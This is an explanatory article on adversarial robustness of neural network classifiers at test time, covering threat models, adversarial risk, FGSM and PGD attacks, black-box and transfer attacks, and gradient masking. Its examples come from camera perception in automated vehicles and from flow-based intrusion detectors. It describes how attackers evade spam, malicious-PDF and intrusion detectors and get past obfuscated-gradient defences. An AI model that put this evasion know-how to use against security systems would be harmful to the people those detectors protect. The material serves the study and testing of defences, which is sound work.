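# Adversarial robustness of neural networks at test time, in automated driving and intrusion detection

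## What a test measures and what an attacker can change

Adversarial robustness is how well a trained neural network performs when someone changes its inputs, within stated limits, to make it fail. Ordinary tests measure only how often a network is right about inputs that nobody has tampered with. A network can score close to 100% on such a test and close to zero once an attacker can alter each input slightly. The difference matters wherever someone could gain from a wrong answer, such as a spammer whose message gets past a filter or an intruder whose traffic a monitoring system labels as harmless.

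### Classifiers, training and tests

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label, or class, from a fixed set. For a photograph, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels and the label might be "panda" or "stop sign". A neural network computes the label in layers. Each layer applies a simple formula to the output of the layer before it, using adjustable constants called parameters or weights. The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the prediction.

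Training adjusts a network's parameters, a little at a time, to lower the average loss over a collection of labelled examples. The loss measures how bad each prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Developers would like to lower the expected loss over all the inputs the network might receive, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that they have only a finite sample from that distribution. So they hold back some labelled examples as test data and measure the share that the finished network gets right, which is called its clean accuracy.

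Clean accuracy predicts later performance only if the training data, the test data and the later inputs all come from the same probability distribution. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that this also assumes that the process generating the data does not depend on the classifier. Spam violates this second assumption because spammers adapt their messages to a filter once it is in use.

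### A vehicle and an intrusion detector

Developers often build an automated vehicle as a chain of stages. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings. Perception software, much of it neural networks, turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as a car 30 metres ahead and a stop sign on the right. Planning software uses that description to choose a path and speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking commands.

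When a camera network outputs a wrong label, the perception system has failed, but whether the car then does anything dangerous depends on the rest of the vehicle's systems. Another sensor may contradict the camera, or the network may label the same object correctly a fraction of a second later. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole vehicle does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that a classifier labeled as speed limit signs, which is a perception failure, and vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane, which is a failure of the whole vehicle.

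A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Many detectors work from flow records, each a row of summary statistics describing one connection, rather than examining every packet (the small unit in which data travels). *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), by Raj, Bastian and colleagues, uses records with 30 entries, including the number of packets in each direction, the longest and shortest packet, the bytes per second and the time between packets. Uneven packet counts in the two directions often indicate scanning or flooding. The detector labels each record as benign or malicious, or names the type of attack.

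The attacker sends packets, though, not statistics, and some rows of statistics don't correspond to any traffic that anyone could send. It therefore helps to distinguish the feature space (the statistics the detector receives) from the traffic space (the packets an attacker can transmit).

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The attacker's changes don't have to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images with changes too small to see, and many people still think the definition requires this.

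The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, published by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. The researchers then shifted every number in the image by a tiny amount, up or down depending on the network's parameters, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. The two pictures look identical. The shift was smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so a standard file could not store the altered picture. The researchers fed the numbers straight into the network, which someone trying to fool a car's camera cannot do.

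In network traffic, an attacker can change the packet counts and timings in the flow record of a port scan, which probes a machine for open entry points, until the detector gives the record some other label. Raj and colleagues made such changes to about 246,000 test records covering benign traffic and eleven types of attack. They allowed each entry to change by one hundredth of its standard deviation. The accuracy of a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees, fell from 99.98% on the unmodified records to about 27%. A neural network was 95.5% accurate on the modified records.

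Those are changes in feature space. The records code TCP, UDP and ICMP as whole numbers, so changing the protocol value by a hundredth of a standard deviation produces a value between the codes that no packet has. The experiment shows how close the random forest's decision boundaries are to its data, but it is much weaker evidence about what an intruder could get past the classifier. The error count also includes attacks mistaken for other attacks, which would still set off an alarm.

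### The size of a change

To limit how much an attacker can change an input, researchers need a measure of how far the changed input is from the original. Most use a norm, which gives the size of a list of differences as a single number. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The differences are 3, −4 and 0.

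- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign: 4.

The norm determines which changes an attacker may make. In a three-pixel image, an L-infinity limit of 4 allows the attacker to change every pixel by 4, but not to change one pixel by 5. An L2 limit of 5 allows the single change of 5 but not the three changes of 4, because their L2 norm is √48, or about 6.9.

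An L-infinity limit leaves an attacker much more room in a real image, which has thousands of numbers, than in one with three pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why for the simplest case, a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change pushes the score the same way. The score moves by ε × m × n in total, where m is the average size of a weight. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so if the weights average 0.1 in size and ε is 0.03, the score moves by about 9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and, with weights of equal size, would typically move the score by less than 0.2.

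Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply, and an attack built on that assumption fooled a wide range of networks. Other explanations include one that Vassilev and colleagues mention, that networks rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. Whatever the explanation, experiments clearly show the difference between designed changes and random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Designed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

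For colour images, the most common limit is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. The attacker can therefore change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. If an attacker could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, "gibbon" would be the right answer. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defences, takes its limits from earlier papers and assumes that no permitted change alters the true label.

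Researchers also tend to reuse the limits from earlier work, because results are comparable only at the same limit. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust networks cheaply, uses a limit of 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work did, but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, where larger changes might alter the correct label.

It is not settled whether people can see a change of 8/255, although such a change is described as "imperceptible". *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the threshold of visibility at 16/255 for small photographs, and the point where the class becomes hard to recognise at 30/255, apparently based on the authors' own inspection. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka tested people, who almost always missed the smallest changes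 but spotted larger ones fairly often. It seems safest to treat 8/255 as a limit within which the label should not change.

### Threat models

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Biggio and Roli describe a widely used threat model in *Wild Patterns* (2017).

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Someone defacing a stop sign may be content with any other label, while an intruder needs the label "benign". Some attackers want to make a system useless to its legitimate users or to extract private data from it, but testing for those attacks requires metrics other than robust accuracy.

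Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each input number affects the output. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers study the case because it shows the worst that could happen. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters. The attacker may send the model queries and observe its answers, or may use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, attacking it, and submitting the results to the real target. Some authors reserve "black-box" for attackers who know almost nothing and call the cases in between "grey-box". Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all about the target. The attacker must at least find out what sort of evidence a detector uses, since padding a malicious program with code that never runs will achieve nothing against a detector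 that only monitors what programs do.

An input's perturbation set consists of all the changed versions of it that the attacker may submit. For images, this is usually every picture within a chosen distance of the original, as measured by a norm. In security work, the attacker's purpose sets the limits, because malware must still work and a spam message must still advertise its product.

Real attackers may ignore the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. Among them, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images.

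Everything so far concerns evasion attacks, which change inputs at test time without changing the trained model. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model fails. A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that no one introduced to defeat the model, such as fog on a road.

### Early history

Biggio and Roli argue that the field began in 2004 with spam, though many papers date it from the later discovery that deep networks are vulnerable. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for each change to a message. They tested naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence word by word, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. A simulated spammer who knew the filter's word statistics and could add up to 20 words got all 481 through. A filter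 rebuilt to anticipate this strategy missed only 93, but the spammer in that test did not know the filter had changed. When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, the contest never settled, because words that had worked for the spammer in one round lost their value in the next and regained it later.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; preprint posted in 2017) extended evasion to nonlinear classifiers. The attack follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input lower the classifier's "malicious" score fastest. The paper tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files that count keywords in the file's structure. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to break the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a file past a linear classifier.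 The attack worked almost as well when the attacker used a substitute model trained on only 100 files in place of the real classifier.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat for most malicious files, which left the attack no slope to follow. Once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks too. Testing with only the simpler attack would have made the networks appear robust when they were not.

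Szegedy and colleagues studied the problem in deep image networks in the same year. They searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a label they chose, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The examples also carried over between models. On handwritten digits, images designed to fool one small network fooled another with half as many units per layer 20.3% of the time, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

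## Robustness as error under the worst nearby test distribution

A threat model says what an attacker may do to a single input. To say how robust a whole model is, researchers average over many inputs, as they do for ordinary accuracy, but let the attacker change each input first. The result is the adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

E is the average over inputs x and labels y from the test distribution, S(x) is the perturbation set of x, f is the model and L is the loss. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks the most damaging change for each input separately. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, describe this as a game in which the learner commits to a model and the attacker moves after seeing both the model and the input.

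If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. Leaving an input unchanged is always permitted, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

### An example with two Gaussian classes

Suppose every input is a list of 100 independent numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, "plus" and "minus". Each number follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the plus class and −0.2 in the minus class. A rule that guessed the class from the sign of a single number would be wrong 42% of the time.

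A much better classifier adds up all 100 numbers and answers "plus" if the total is positive. For the plus class, the total has a mean of 100 × 0.2 = 20. The variances add up to 100, so the total has a standard deviation of 10. The classifier gets a plus example wrong only when the total falls more than two standard deviations below the mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. For the minus class, the total has a mean of −20 and the same standard deviation, so the error rate is also 2.3%.

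An attacker can now change each number by at most ε, which is an L-infinity limit. The best attack on a plus input lowers every number by ε, which reduces the total by 100ε.

| Change to each number | Mean total, plus class | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.3% |
| 0.1, attacker's choice of direction | 10 | 15.9% |
| 0.2, attacker's choice of direction | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3, attacker's choice of direction | −10 | 84.1% |
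| 0.1, random direction | 20 | 2.3% |

A change of 0.1 is a tenth of each number's standard deviation and would be hard to spot in any single number. Random changes of the same size leave the mean of the total at 20 and raise its standard deviation only from 10 to about 10.05.

After the attack with ε = 0.1, the data look like two Gaussian classes with means of 0.1 and −0.1. Adding up the numbers is the best way to tell these classes apart, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 15.9% in this problem. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) derives the general version of this limit for two equally common classes. If two inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point, and no classifier can then label both correctly. The lowest achievable adversarial risk depends on how much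 of one class an attacker can pair with the other in this way.

### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

The formula for adversarial risk compares the model's answer on the changed input with the label of the original. Other papers use other comparisons. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what the answer on the changed input has to differ from:

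- the model's answer on the original input ("prediction change");
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- the true label of the changed input ("error region").

All three agree if the model classified the original input correctly and no permitted change alters the true label. They differ when either condition fails.

An intrusion detector that labels everything "benign" misses every attack, but it is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition because its prediction never changes. The definitions also disagree about a fire alarm that sounds exactly when its reading is above 30 degrees. If someone changes a reading of 30.05 to 29.95, the alarm stays silent, which is the right response to 29.95. This is a failure under the other two definitions, but not under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because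 it gives a perfect classifier an adversarial risk of zero.

The definitions can give very different results for the same rule. Diochnos and colleagues compared them on rules that answer "yes" to a string of bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true answer depends on 2 bits, but the learned rule requires those 2 and 18 others to be 1. In a random string, about 10 of the 20 bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to change the rule's answer from "no" to "yes". To make the rule wrong, the attacker only has to set the 2 bits that matter to 1, which takes about one flip on average. The true answer is then "yes", while the rule still answers "no".

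Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that testers rarely have true labels for changed inputs. Benchmarks therefore use the original label and assume that the limit on changes is small enough to preserve it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* for the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They attacked their own best classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 74%, and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label and that people would score only about 90% on attacked images.

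The human study was small, and its images came from attacks on a network with robust training. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such attacks confuse people more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Still, the study weakens the assumption that perturbations within 8/255 always preserve the label. A model with 100% robust accuracy on this benchmark would have to label as horses some pictures that people no longer take for horses. Bad labels could explain at most about 10 of the 26 percentage points that the classifier lost, so most of its failures were real.

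### From moving points to moving distributions

In the Gaussian example, the attack changed the means of the test distribution from 0.2 and −0.2 to 0.1 and −0.1. Any attack on individual inputs similarly turns the test distribution into a new one. Researchers use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the new distribution is from the old one.

A distribution is like heaps of earth, with more earth where inputs are more likely. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each place to each other place to turn one distribution into another. Each plan is scored by how far it moves the earth, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest score of any plan. The score depends on the distance's "order". Order 1 uses the average distance moved, order 2 uses the square root of the average squared distance, and order infinity uses the longest distance that any of the earth moves. If someone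 changes one image by 8 units in a test set of 100 very different images, the old and new sets are 0.08 apart at order 1, 0.8 apart at order 2 and 8 apart at order infinity. An evasion attacker cannot alter the true labels, so plans may not move earth from one label to another.

Pydi and Jog proved that an attacker who can move each input by at most ε can raise the expected loss exactly as much as one who can replace the test distribution with any other in the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around it. Adversarial risk is therefore the expected loss under the worst test distribution in that ball.

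The proof uses the fact that the expected loss depends only on which inputs and labels reach the model, not on where each input started. If an attacker moves every input by at most ε, those moves form a transport plan in which nothing travels farther than ε, so the new distribution lies inside the ball. Conversely, for any distribution in the ball, some plan turns the original distribution into it without moving anything farther than ε. (The definition only guarantees plans that come arbitrarily close to this limit, but a compactness argument produces one that meets it.) The attacker can follow this plan by sending each input x wherever the plan sends the probability mass at x, choosing at random if the plan splits that mass between several places. Both attackers can therefore produce the same distributions, so their worst cases are equal.

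The maximum loss over infinitely many changes to an input can be too irregular a function to have an average. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, gave conditions that prevent this. For inputs that are lists of numbers, the loss only has to be Lebesgue measurable, a very weak requirement that the losses used with neural networks meet. They also showed that if the loss is continuous, as cross-entropy normally is, a fixed rule for moving inputs achieves the worst case, so the attacker gains nothing by acting at random.

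An attacker whose budget applies at a finite order is stronger. The average distance travelled is never more than the longest, so the order-2 ball of radius ε contains every distribution in the order-infinity ball, and others. The attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others farther than ε. In the Gaussian example, a budget of 0.1 produces an error of 15.9% at order infinity and about 52% at order 2. The best order-2 attack moves only the inputs nearest the decision boundary, roughly half of them, each just far enough to cross it. For some inputs, this means changing every number by 0.21.

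Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, calculated how much a small budget in the order-1 Wasserstein distance can raise the error on a finite set of inputs. The attacker uses the whole budget on the correctly classified inputs nearest the boundary, and the error rises by the budget divided by their distance from it. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, all classified correctly, and the nearest is 0.5 from the boundary. A budget of 0.04 then moves four-fifths of that input's probability across the boundary, which adds 8 percentage points of error. If each input could instead move by at most 0.04, the error would not rise, because no input could reach the boundary.

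Real networks show the same effect. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacked leading defended networks from the RobustBench collection on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The networks' average accuracy was 57.7% when the limit applied to each image and 45.5% when it applied at order 2. The 45.5% figure comes from a new attack with few others to compare it with, and a better attack might lower it further. However, the limit on each image more accurately models an attacker who must keep every image looking normal.

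### Why a stored test set is not enough

The worst distribution in the ball depends on the model being tested. Pydi and Jog construct it by moving each input across the model's decision boundary wherever the boundary is within reach. Because different models have different boundaries, testers cannot collect the worst inputs once and reuse them to grade every later model, as they can with an ordinary test set.

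In the Gaussian example, suppose a tester attacks the summing classifier with a limit of 0.1 and saves the changed inputs. A second classifier has learned to subtract 10 of the 100 numbers it should add. Its error is 5.5% on clean inputs and 21.2% on the saved ones. An attacker who knows about this mistake would push those ten numbers the other way and raise the error to 27.4%. The saved inputs all obey the limit, so the error on them can understate the adversarial risk but can't overstate it.

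The two classifiers in this example agree on 90 numbers out of 100, but deep networks can differ much more. The digit images that Szegedy and colleagues designed to fool one small network usually failed to fool another. A tester who relied on those images alone would have thought the second network fairly robust. Testers therefore run an attack algorithm separately against each model, and the result is only as reliable as the algorithm's search.

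A fixed distribution can still give a lower bound on every model's adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog proved that, in two-class problems, there is a pair of nearby class distributions on which the best classifier's error equals the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach. The Gaussians with means of 0.1 and −0.1 are such a pair.

### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Camera noise and errors in a lidar reading don't search for the change that will do most harm. For disturbances like these, Wang and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with a second average:

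statistically robust risk = E [ average over x′ from p(x′ | x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here p(x′ | x) is the distribution of noisy versions of x. In the Gaussian example, with changes of 0.1, the average-case error is 2.3% and the worst-case error is 15.9%.

The gap can be far larger in a deep network. For *PRBench*, a benchmark for robustness to random changes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They tested each version against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and against random noise added to the images. The noise figures below are the share of the network's correct answers that stayed correct under noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

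| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survive noise of 0.03 | Survive noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Noise of 0.03 barely affects the ordinary network, but the attack makes it misclassify every image. Training on noisy images helps against noise but not against the attack. Adversarial training, which uses inputs that an attack perturbs again at each training step, helps against both, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise generally comes "for free" with it.

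That conclusion needs qualifying, because the noise columns leave out images that the network already got wrong without noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough accuracy for all images. With noise of 0.03, this is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. With noise of 0.12, it is about 45% for the ordinary network and 80% for the adversarially trained one. Someone who expects only mild noise and no attacker would do better with the ordinary network.

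Choosing a model by its worst-case risk can also lead to the wrong choice when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues give the example of two networks that read medical scans. The first withstands every permitted change on 80% of scans, but random noise often causes errors on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random disturbances overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. If noisy equipment is the only danger, the second is better for patients, even though its worst-case risk is higher.

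Average-case risk is easier to measure too. A tester can estimate it by drawing random changes and counting the errors, whereas measuring worst-case risk requires a search for the most harmful change, which the search may miss. The tester must still choose a noise distribution, and estimating the probability of very rare failures for a single input requires special sampling methods.

The average, however, is a poor measure of robustness against an attacker. If only one random change in 1,000 gets a malicious file past a detector, the average-case figure for that file is 99.9%, but an attacker who can try 3,000 random changes has about a 95% chance of getting through. An attacker who can follow the model's gradient may need only one try.

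Some researchers seek a compromise between worst-case and average-case robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes requiring a correct answer under most, but not all, changes to an input. By a measure of this kind in *PRBench*, about 90% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly were still classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) link the two approaches by deriving a lower limit on average-case robustness under Gaussian noise. Training a network to raise that limit is a form of adversarial training that gives the most extreme examples less weight.

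### What a norm leaves out

The definition of adversarial risk works for any perturbation set, but its weak point is the choice of set. For images, the set usually contains all perturbations whose norm is within a fixed limit.

Many changes that preserve the meaning of a picture fall outside that set. For example, brightening every colour value by 10/255 exceeds a limit of 8/255, and shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost the full range. Wang and colleagues note that it would be natural to define robustness over all changes that preserve meaning if the aim is a machine that sees as people do. They consider full robustness in that sense typically unattainable even for handwritten digits, and nobody has a formula that lists such changes for photographs.

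The set doesn't match what attackers can do either. Someone with a sticker can change a small part of a stop sign as much as they like, but can't control the individual pixels a camera records. An intruder can greatly change parts of a flow record by adding or delaying packets, but some small changes to the record match no real traffic.

This mismatch limits what we can infer about real attacks from robust accuracy. If the perturbation set includes everything the attacker could do, high robust accuracy means that the attacker will usually fail. If the attacker could make every change in the set, low robust accuracy means that an attacker who searches well enough will often succeed. A norm limit on changes to stop signs or flow records satisfies neither condition, so we need further evidence to predict how often real attacks would succeed.

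A small norm limit also excludes changes in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If nine-tenths of its test images show daytime scenes, it misses 2.9% overall. If it is then used only at night, it misses 20%, although no individual image has been altered. Turning the old test distribution into the new one requires moving probability from daytime images to night-time images, and these differ by much more than 8/255.

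*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows for both kinds of change. It reverses the problem by fixing an unacceptable level of error and finding the smallest change to the data that would produce it. Its measure of change applies one penalty to moving inputs and another to changing how common they are. If the penalty on changing frequencies is infinite, only moves count, as in adversarial risk, while an infinite penalty on moves gives a measure that covers cases like the night-time detector but ignores altered images.

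## How attacks measure robustness

Adversarial risk involves a maximum over every permitted change to every input, and nobody can find that maximum for a deep network by trying every change. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight brightness levels. Each value then has up to 17 options, so the number of permitted images can have about 3,780 digits.

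Testers therefore search the perturbation set with an algorithm called an attack. If the attack finds a misclassified image, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it. If the attack finds nothing, either no such image exists or the search missed it. So the share of test inputs that survive an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and establishing a lower bound requires a proof. A better attack can lower the upper bound by finding failures that earlier attacks missed.

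Testers can combine attacks by counting an input as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack defeats images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another defeats images 21 to 50, robust accuracy is at most 50%, although each attack alone would give an estimate of 70%.

### Following the gradient

Most attacks with access to the parameters use the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network.

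The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at the original input, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. Each number in the input moves by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the uphill direction is the same everywhere, so FGSM's single step produces the worst permitted input. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into the probability of one of two classes. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. FGSM changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range and raised the error to 99%, the highest that any attack within that limit could cause.

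FGSM chooses its direction using the loss gradient at the original input, but in a neural network the gradient can change as the input moves in that direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction FGSM takes than in random directions. As a result, FGSM can miss adversarial examples.

FGSM can fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose a model takes two input numbers, the attacker may change each by up to 10, and changes of a and b raise the loss by a + 0.1b − 0.05ab. The model gives a wrong answer once the loss has risen by more than 10. At the original input, a small increase in either number raises the loss, so FGSM adds 10 to both. The loss rises by only 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, and the model still answers correctly. Adding 10 to the first number and subtracting 10 from the second would have raised the loss by 10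 − 1 + 5 = 14, enough to cause a wrong answer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds this better attack because it takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

The step size is α. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if a step has gone too far. For an L-infinity limit, this means cutting each change back to at most ε, and also keeping each colour value within its valid range. With a step size of 4, PGD does the following in the example:

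| Step | Change to first number | Change to second number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10 (cut back from 12) | −4 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 10 | −8 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 (cut back from −12) | 14.0 |

After the first step, raising the second number no longer raises the loss, so PGD starts lowering it. The model fails at step 3. For an L2 limit, PGD usually uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole change to the permitted length.

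The tester has to choose the step size and the number of steps. Fifty steps of 0.1/255 can move a colour value by at most 5/255, so they can't reach a limit of 8/255. Very large steps can jump back and forth over the best point.

PGD may also stop at a minor peak of the loss. Testers therefore restart it from random points in the perturbation set and keep the most damaging result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better peaks than PGD does, though they noted that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist.

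### Smallest changes, black boxes and substitutes

Some attacks search for the smallest change that makes the model fail, instead of working within a fixed limit. One run gives the size of that change for each input, which is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every limit. At a limit of 8/255, for example, the estimate is the share of inputs that needed a change larger than 8/255. The true smallest change may be smaller than the one the attack found, so these estimates are also upper bounds.

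*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should report the whole curve, because the ranking of defences depends on the limit. In its tests of 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 limit varied. This may be partly because about half of the networks had been trained against L-infinity attacks, not L2 attacks.

Black-box attacks differ in what the attacker can see. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability of each class. Square Attack, for example, alters a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it lowers the probability of the correct class relative to the others. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. HopSkipJump, an attack of this kind, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the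 original, using queries to keep it on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Transfer attacks need no queries while the attacker is designing the images, but they are weaker. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against PGD and 64% against transfer attacks, so testing it only with transfer attacks would have overstated its robustness by at least 18 percentage points. The strength of a transfer attack also depends on the substitute network. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples designed on an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those designed on the adversarially trained one.

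### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. In an early case from 2013, some malicious-PDF detectors looked robust because their scores were nearly flat.

Rounding alone can make PGD fail. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 6, 1 and 0, so that softmax assigns the first class a probability of 99.1%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 40 changes no predictions, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the probabilities of the two wrong classes fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ and less, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is computed from those probabilities, so it also becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started.

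In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which the computed gradient was zero for almost every colour value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to measure the network's robustness much more accurately.

The best-known exposure of gradient masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three causes they identified, each of which calls for a different attack:

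- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no useful slope. Rounding is an example, because its output stays flat and then jumps. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but pretend, when calculating the gradient, that it leaves the numbers unchanged.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence alters the image or the network at random, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker can average the gradients over many random draws.
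- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs the input through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can sometimes restate the search in other variables so that the chain drops out.

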